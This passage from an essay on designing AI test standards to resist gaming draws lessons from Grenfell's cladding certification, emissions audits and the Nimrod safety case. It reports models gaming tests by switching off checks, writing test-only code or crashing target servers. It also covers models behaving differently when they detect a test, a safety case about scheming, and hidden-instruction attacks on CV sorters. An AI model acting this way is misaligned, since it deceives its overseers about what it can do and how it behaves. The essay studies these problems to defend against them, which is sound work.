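The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a private test house that had once been a government laboratory, carried out the cladding tests. According to the Inquiry, the BRE technician in charge of the second Celotex test knew about the magnesium oxide boards and deliberately left them out of the report. He denied it. Two colleagues checked the report and missed the boards, although one of its photographs clearly showed them.

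The Inquiry concluded that BRE had grown too close to its customers and had sacrificed rigour and independence for the sake of its finances. BRE did sometimes resist pressure from customers. When a wall with K15 failed in March 2014, BRE refused to change the verdict even after Kingspan complained formally and said it was consulting lawyers.

Manufacturers also paid for certificates, which many architects and building inspectors relied on instead of reading test reports. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified that K15 "will not contribute to the development stages of a fire". At the hearings, nobody from Kingspan or the BBA could explain the basis for this claim. The BBA had also negotiated the wording with Kingspan.

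LABC, the organisation that represents council building inspectors, issued a second certificate. It had a surveyor in Herefordshire, a county with no buildings over 18 metres tall, write it. He had no experience of fire testing and said that LABC told him to rely on the BBA's certificate. His certificate wrongly stated that K15 could count as a material of "limited combustibility". A Kingspan manager who saw the draft called it "GOLD", and soon after LABC issued it, he told colleagues to do no more large-scale tests.

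The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was supposed to check the organisations that test and certify products. Its income comes mainly from fees paid by the organisations it accredits. Between 2008 and 2016 it watched BRE carry out one BS 8414 test, and it assessed the BBA's work on walls and cladding once. The Inquiry found that UKAS had relied too much on trust. Companies that certify AI management systems also rely on accreditation, so the value of an accreditation mark on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on how well the accreditor inspects those companies.

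A public inquiry cannot decide whether anyone committed a crime. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that London's police sent prosecutors files on 20 companies and 54 people in September 2026. Possible charges include corporate manslaughter and fraud. Prosecutors have promised decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026).

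### Which version of the AI did the test house see?

An AI product, like a wall, is a combination of parts. These include the model, the company's hidden instructions to it (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as a web browser. A safety result for one combination may not hold for another.

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of harmful requests, and a filter catches 90% of those answers. A test of the whole product would measure a rate of 0.2%. If a business customer then gets the model without the filter, its users will see dangerous answers at ten times the measured rate.

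A new system prompt can have a similar effect. A lab may test its chatbot with instructions to be cautious about medical questions, while a company that licenses the model tells it to sound confident and keep customers talking. Tools change what harm is possible. A model that only writes text may give bad advice about deleting files, but one with access to a computer can delete them itself.

Updates correspond most closely to Kingspan's change of formula. If each monthly update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that the original test would have caught, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is

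$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

None of this requires dishonesty. A lab may change a filter because it blocks too many harmless requests, or compress a model to make it cheaper to run, without thinking of the safety test. Some differences are deliberate and useful, as when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards. Such a result misleads only if the report omits which version it describes or someone applies the figure to a different version.

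The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count, which is sensible for a system that keeps learning. But the provider is the first to judge whether any other change is substantial. Kingspan also had an internal procedure for changes, which included fire testing. A manager signed off the testing step in February 2008, more than a year after the new K15 went on sale, although the tests were still under way. He later said that signing off meant only that the work was "in hand".

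Checking that the version sold matches the version tested is in one respect easier for AI than for insulation, because copies of a model can be identical, while two foam boards from the same factory always differ slightly. A test house can compute a short digital fingerprint of the model's files, and an authority can later check whether the model in use has the same one. The fingerprint would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and tool settings, or a provider could change them without changing the fingerprint.

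When a model runs only on the lab's servers, outsiders can't compute the fingerprint. A test house could open an ordinary customer account and repeat part of the test, much as IIHS buys its cars from dealers. If the results were clearly worse than in the official test, the lab would have to explain why. The account would need to be anonymous, because the lab could otherwise send the tester's questions to a safer version of the model.

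Testing every configuration of an AI model is impractical, since ten system prompts, five filter settings and eight sets of tools already make 400 combinations. Cladding companies had the same difficulty, because each large-scale test was expensive and there were many possible walls. They often relied on "desktop" assessments, in which an expert judged from earlier tests whether a different wall would pass. In 2016 NHBC, a large building-control and warranty company, went further and published guidance that accepted whole groups of walls on the basis of such assessments. It withdrew the guidance two weeks after the Grenfell fire.

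A provider could reduce the work by testing the riskiest combination it allows, with the weakest filters and the most powerful tools. If that passes, the milder ones are probably safe too. But parts can interact in ways that are hard to predict. The fire barriers at Grenfell Tower were meant to swell in a fire and close the gap behind the panels. They had done this between two concrete beams, but they couldn't seal the gap if a panel had buckled or fallen off. Similarly, a filter that checks everything a chatbot says may work well until the chatbot gets a tool for writing files, which the filter doesn't check.

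## How test procedures could be written to resist gaming

No test procedure will cover every combination of model, filter and tool, but a standards committee can write one so that gaming it takes more effort than reducing the risk. Committees can draw on plenty of experience from fuel, crash and fire tests, but less from AI testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

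### Cases from real use

The old European fuel test measured cars in conditions that drivers rarely met. A clause to prevent this in AI could read as follows ("shall" marks a requirement in standards):

> The test house shall draw cases from records of real use, or from a documented estimate of that use if the product is not yet on sale. It shall test the product with the settings that customers get.

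Diesels approved in on-road tests have lower emissions, which is the best evidence for this rule. For AI, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute used records of its own staff working with Claude Code, a programming assistant, to check how realistic its test scenarios were. This shows the method is practical, but not yet that it leads to safer products.

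Collecting such records costs money, and someone has to remove personal details from CVs or medical scans. A bigger problem is that ordinary use contains few dangerous cases. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none. The test house therefore has to add rare cases deliberately and report them separately, so they don't distort the estimate of everyday performance.

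### A fresh draw from a hidden pool

A company can rehearse for a fixed test, as Celotex did when it put fireproof boards at the sensors. A committee could require a late draw:

> After the provider has frozen the design, the test house shall draw at least 400 cases at random from a pool that the provider has not seen. It shall replace at least a third of the pool each year.

A late draw also protects against luck. Suppose a system would pass 90% of all possible cases. On a test of 400 cases, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate, is

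$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}} = 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. If a provider tries 20 equally good, independent variants on the same test, the best one will on average score about 1.87 standard errors too high:

$$0.90 + 1.87 \times 0.015 \approx 0.928.$$

The provider can then report 92.8% for a system whose true rate is 90%. The table shows how this affects a pass mark of 92%, which the system's true rate does not meet.

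| Variants tried | Average best score | Chance that at least one reaches 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 42% |
| 20 | 92.8% | 89% |
| 100 | 93.8% | Over 99% |

If the test house then tests the winning variant on 400 new cases, the variant's score falls back to 90% on average, because luck on the old cases does not carry over. Its chance of reaching 92% is again 10%, however many variants the provider tried. The clause must also limit how often the provider can repeat this test, or require it to publish every result. Otherwise the provider can take the test 20 times and report only the best score.

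Real variants are usually related and tend to get the same cases right, which reduces the gain from luck. But a provider that studies its mistakes after each attempt can gain more than it would from luck alone. A larger test also reduces the gain from luck. With 1,600 cases, the standard error halves and the best of 20 variants averages 91.4%.

The problem also affects honest testers who adjust their instructions to a model until it performs well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to make these adjustments on one set of cases and report results from another. It calls failing to do so one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of testing.

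Hidden pools of test data already exist. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a voluntary programme in which outside organisations contribute unpublished data and NIST tests models on it in a closed environment. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, so it has not yet been shown to prevent gaming.

The closed environment matters because a lab that runs a model on its own servers can see every question. Suppose the pool has 10,000 cases and the lab takes ten tests of 400 randomly drawn cases. It will have seen about a third of the pool. If its model learns those cases perfectly and still gets 90% of the others right, its score rises to about 93%. A closed environment prevents this, but labs may be reluctant to hand over their most valuable models. The alternative is to renew the pool more often, which is expensive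 when a radiologist or a virologist has to write and check each new case.

### The worst group and the worst condition

An average let the fracture detector pass while it missed half the fractures on old scanners. The committee could require the weakest result to appear beside the average:

> The report shall give the result and margin of error for every group and condition in the test plan. It shall show the lowest result as prominently as the average.

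Most carmakers strengthened the passenger side of American cars once IIHS tested it too, which is a good precedent. The International Network also suggests using worst-case statistics when a test is meant to assess risk.

Most of the cost comes from the test cases that each additional group needs. The rule can also be unfair. If a system's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten groups and the test has 100 cases per group, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 85% by chance alone. A provider that tests more groups will tend to look worse, so it has a reason to test fewer.

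The standards committee should set the list of groups itself and fail a product only when a group's score falls below the pass mark by more than the margin of error. It should also require a minimum number of cases per group, because with 25 cases the margin is about 12 points either way, and a seriously flawed product could pass.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks favours filters that recognise only that list, as in the CV-sorter example, so the tester needs freedom to change the attacks:

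> The tester shall know how the defences work and may change an attack after seeing the result. The report shall list the successful attacks and the hours spent.

CAISI sees competitions to invent new attacks as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* recommends giving outside testers enough time and access to design their own tests. Both organisations test AI themselves, so they have a professional interest in how tests are designed, but also experience of how often first attempts fail.

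Skilled attackers are expensive, and a provider that fails may complain that it faced a better team than its competitor did. Testing every product for the same number of hours reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it. The result should also be worded carefully, because criminals have no time limit and a product that withstood 80 hours of attacks may not withstand 800.

### Mitigations on unfamiliar cases

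SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra and confirmed the repair with the same test. A standard could ask for more:

> For each mitigation, the provider shall list the kinds of case it used in development. The test house shall include at least two relevant kinds not on the list.

The test house has to hold back whole kinds of attack for the final test, such as instructions inside a photograph or in another language. The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the test cases for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final test, which exposes a system that has only learned particular answers. But if the cases are split at random, both parts may contain CVs with instructions in white text, and a filter that looks for white text will do well on both.

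The provider shouldn't be the one to hold back kinds of attack from training for use in testing. If it leaves out two known kinds, customers get a product with two avoidable weaknesses. If it adds them to the training after testing, it sells a different version from the one it tested. A test house can avoid both problems by keeping its own unpublished kinds of attack.

People will disagree about what counts as a new kind. A melanoma app should not have to diagnose eczema, so the rule has to stay within the product's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the evidence for the others, because it comes mostly from known failures of narrow fixes rather than from a regulator's experience with the requirement.

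### Probing for test detection

For AI, a ban on test detection like the one in the EU's appliance rules needs a measurement beside it, because the detection may be unintended:

> The provider shall not design or train the product to behave differently in a test. The test house shall run each of at least 200 cases in two versions that differ only in signs that the product is being tested, and shall report the difference in the product's behaviour between them.

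A test procedure could require running each case twice, once as written and once without the signs that it is a test, and comparing the results. These signs include a customer called "Test User", suspiciously round numbers and a story in which every clue points to one temptation. The ANTICSS project identified suspicious appliances in a similar way, by testing them under the standard procedure and again under slightly different conditions. Running a few hundred AI cases twice costs little.

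Researchers also measure whether models mention being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a ten-point scale from Petri, a tool for automated audits. A model scores 10 if it states, without a hint from the auditor, that it is in a safety test and gives its evidence. It scores at least 7 if it states that it is playing a role. But the International Network warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

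A standard should not set a pass mark for how often a model says it suspects it is being tested. The simplest way for a provider to comply would be to train the model not to voice its suspicions, and testers would lose one of their few clues that it had recognised a test. A limit on how differently the model behaves when it is being tested gives the provider less reason to hide anything.

A capable model may recognise both versions as tests, and no wording can solve this. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* makes the problem a little less worrying. If a task itself makes a model suspicious, the model will be just as suspicious when real users bring the same task, so the test still predicts its behaviour. The test house can then concentrate on signs that appear only in tests.

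Some models get good scores without doing the task. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old test records for cheating. In one set of hacking tasks, at least 4.8% of the records showed a model succeeding by crashing the target server instead of exploiting a particular flaw. On programming tests, some models switched off checks or added code that worked only for the test. In two other sets of tasks, the rate was below 1%. But the scores didn't show the cheating, so a standard should require someone to read a sample of the records.

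### The version on sale

Kingspan used a 2005 fire test to sell insulation with a different chemistry. An AI standard could prevent the equivalent by tying each result to one configuration:

> A result applies only to the model, system prompt, filters and tools that the report identifies. After changing any of these, the provider shall repeat a shortened version of the test.

The International Network advises testers to record a model's host and all relevant settings as well as its version, because different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one company may have compressed the model to save money.

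Running a short test after each update keeps testing costs down. Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 90%, and the provider tests it on 100 fresh cases after every update, running the full test if the score falls below 85%. A harmless update will trigger the full test about once in 25 times. An update that lowers the true rate to 80% will trigger it almost nine times in ten. The short test will often miss smaller declines, so a full test every year is still necessary.

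Providers will object that testing delays urgent repairs. This is a reasonable objection for security faults, so the standard could let providers release an emergency fix first and test it within a week.

### Incidents after release

Even a perfect score leaves room for many failures. If a system passes all 400 cases, its true failure rate could still be about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence. With a million uses a month, that would be 7,500 failures. The provider should therefore have to check its test against experience:

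> The provider shall state the failure rate it expects in use and compare it with recorded incidents every six months. If the real rate is more than twice the stated rate, the test result lapses.

The fuel monitors in European cars and IIHS's comparison of its ratings with driver deaths show how useful it can be to check the test as well as the product.

The rule can penalise a provider that looks hard for incidents, because it will find more of them and may lose its test result, while a careless competitor keeps its own. Reports from hospitals, customers and regulators reduce the careless provider's advantage, but only for harm that someone notices. Most wrong rejections by a CV sorter go unreported, so to find them the employer would have to interview a random sample of rejected applicants, which costs more than reading a log.

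### An expiry date

IIHS's original frontal test took years to stop rewarding improvement. AI tests age faster. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. A standard could limit its own life:

> This procedure expires two years after publication. A result obtained under it remains valid until the date on the report.

Committees can work at that speed. UL, an American safety organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600, its standard for self-driving vehicles, in April 2020, the second in March 2022 and the third a year later. A committee can also keep the method and update only the test cases, which takes much less negotiation.

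But the European AI standards missed their deadline by more than a year. If a test procedure expired before its successor was ready, providers would lose their presumption of conformity through no fault of their own. A sensible compromise would be to keep the old test in force as a minimum and label each new result to show that the procedure has expired. Buyers could then see that a good score no longer meant much, and the committee would have a public reminder of its delay.

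### Who tests and who pays

All these rules depend on a tester willing to report a bad result. The best evidence on how to get one comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state regulator that covered 473 plants.

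Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. This happened even though auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports.

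The auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but when independent engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, many of them just below the limit.

Duflo and colleagues randomly selected half the plants for a new system with four changes:

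- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks more closely earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, where their income did not depend on pleasing the plant, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms.

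The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because honest reports changed behaviour where a bad report had serious consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

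Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Two years may also have been too short to show whether auditors and the engineers who check them would eventually learn to collude.

For AI, an authority could assign the test house at random, pay it from fees collected from all providers, and have a second test house repeat one test in five on fresh cases. Repeating a test is easier for AI models than for chimneys, because a chimney's emissions vary from day to day, while a copy of a model stays the same. Random assignment is harder, because few test houses understand both language models and radiology, and choosing at random between two makes little difference.

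Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems under the AI Act assess their own systems, so reforms to outside testing would not affect them. Authorities could still back-check some of these systems. Suppose gaming the test saves a company €100,000, and a back-check always exposes it. If the authority checks 5% of products, gaming pays unless exposure costs the company at least €2 million. If it checks 20%, €500,000 is enough. An authority that can check only a few products therefore needs heavy penalties. New York's bias-audit law has had few checks and light penalties.

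### A safety case instead of a fixed test

A standard could also ask the provider for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For a self-driving car, one claim might be that the car will stop for pedestrians at night. The argument would cover how far away the sensors can detect people and how quickly the brakes work, and the evidence would include test results and records from the road.

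UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) presents this as a departure from traditional UL standards. Philip Koopman, the engineer who worked with UL on the first edition, argued that a safety case gives UL the flexibility to deal with fast-changing technology. The standard, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), lists points developers must consider and says the lists are incomplete. It calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

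Having a reviewer assess a company's written safety argument is harder to game than a single number, since a good reviewer can ask about any hazard, including one the committee never thought of. But the company then has to persuade a reader, and hiring a better writer may be the cheapest way to do that.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the Ministry of Defence's safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger. According to the Review's executive summary, those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

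*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. Engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked a proper solution. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". One of the wider faults he lists is that auditors examined the process but not the substance, which is also a weakness of management-system audits.

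Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter, writing them with the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases", because the old name encourages authors to prove what they already believe. A hospital's radiologists could similarly help write the risk case for a fracture detector, since they know which scans they rely on it to read.

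AI labs have started to write safety cases, and outside reviewers have found familiar faults in them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it. But they found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google.

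DeepMind argued in part that a model would need stealth at the level of the best humans to do severe harm. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also wanted DeepMind to justify how long its argument would remain valid, because it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind was working to improve some of them.

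Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*) say that AI safety cases focus too much on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, not just because the finished aircraft passes its tests. An AI safety case should likewise cover earlier choices, such as which hazardous material to leave out of the training data. Developers would then get credit for filtering that data, which a test of refusals does not measure.

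Safety cases and tests can correct each other's weaknesses. Good writing cannot improve the result of a fresh, hidden test, and a safety case requires the developer to explain why the tested hazards are the ones that matter. However, using both takes a lot of work. Six people spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. That is reasonable for a frontier model or a self-driving lorry, but no authority could spare that much staff time for every CV-sorting tool.

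### Legal certainty and reproducibility

If the test cases are secret, a provider can't be certain before launch that its product will pass. This is a serious legal objection, because a company should be able to find out what the rules require. The committee can respond by publishing the method, the scoring, the pass mark and a set of practice cases. The driving test also keeps some details from learners, such as which junctions the examiner will choose, and few people think this makes it unlawful.

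The remaining uncertainty is mostly sampling error, and a committee can decide how much of it to accept. Suppose the pass mark is 90%. A product with a true pass rate of 92% has about a 6% chance of failing a test of 400 cases, and about a 0.2% chance with 1,600. A provider that fails could have the right to one retest with new cases, but allowing more retests would bring back the problem of repeated attempts.

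Renewing the pool of test cases must not penalise companies retrospectively. A product that passed in March should keep its result until its stated expiry date, even if the April cases are harder, unless incidents show that the product is dangerous.

Reproducibility is a weaker objection, because a test can be reproducible without using identical questions. If a system would pass 90% of the cases in a pool, and two test houses each test it on 400 cases drawn from that pool, their scores will differ by no more than about four percentage points 19 times out of 20. The test house can also keep each set of cases under seal, so that an authority or a court can repeat the exact test in a dispute. A changing test doesn't allow a precise comparison between a product tested this year and another tested three years ago. Keeping a small group of hidden cases the same from year to year would help, though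 some of them might eventually leak.

Letting testers adapt their attacks reduces reproducibility, since two teams will find different weaknesses. A standard could use random test cases to set the pass mark and adaptive attacks to find faults that the provider has to fix. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even if a second team would have missed it.

### The burden on small firms

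A full test costs roughly the same for a company of any size. A €50,000 test would take 5% of revenue at a start-up with €1 million in revenue, but 0.005% at a company with €1 billion. Retesting after updates, reporting separate results for each group and using skilled attackers all raise the cost. The International Network acknowledges that outside testers often have limited resources too, and that nobody has settled which steps they should prioritize.

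Large companies are also better able to game tests, because only a company with plenty of engineers and computing power can prepare 20 or more variants for a fixed test, as Meta did with 27 for Chatbot Arena. A fresh test removes that advantage. Fees proportional to revenue could also fund a shared pool of test cases without charging start-ups as much as large companies.

The number of test cases and the amount of adaptive testing should depend on how many people a product affects and how badly it could harm them. Small firms should not be exempt altogether, because a company with three employees can sell a CV sorter that screens a million applicants. A small firm with a widely used, high-risk product would still face a large test, and it would need help with the cost rather than an easier pass mark.
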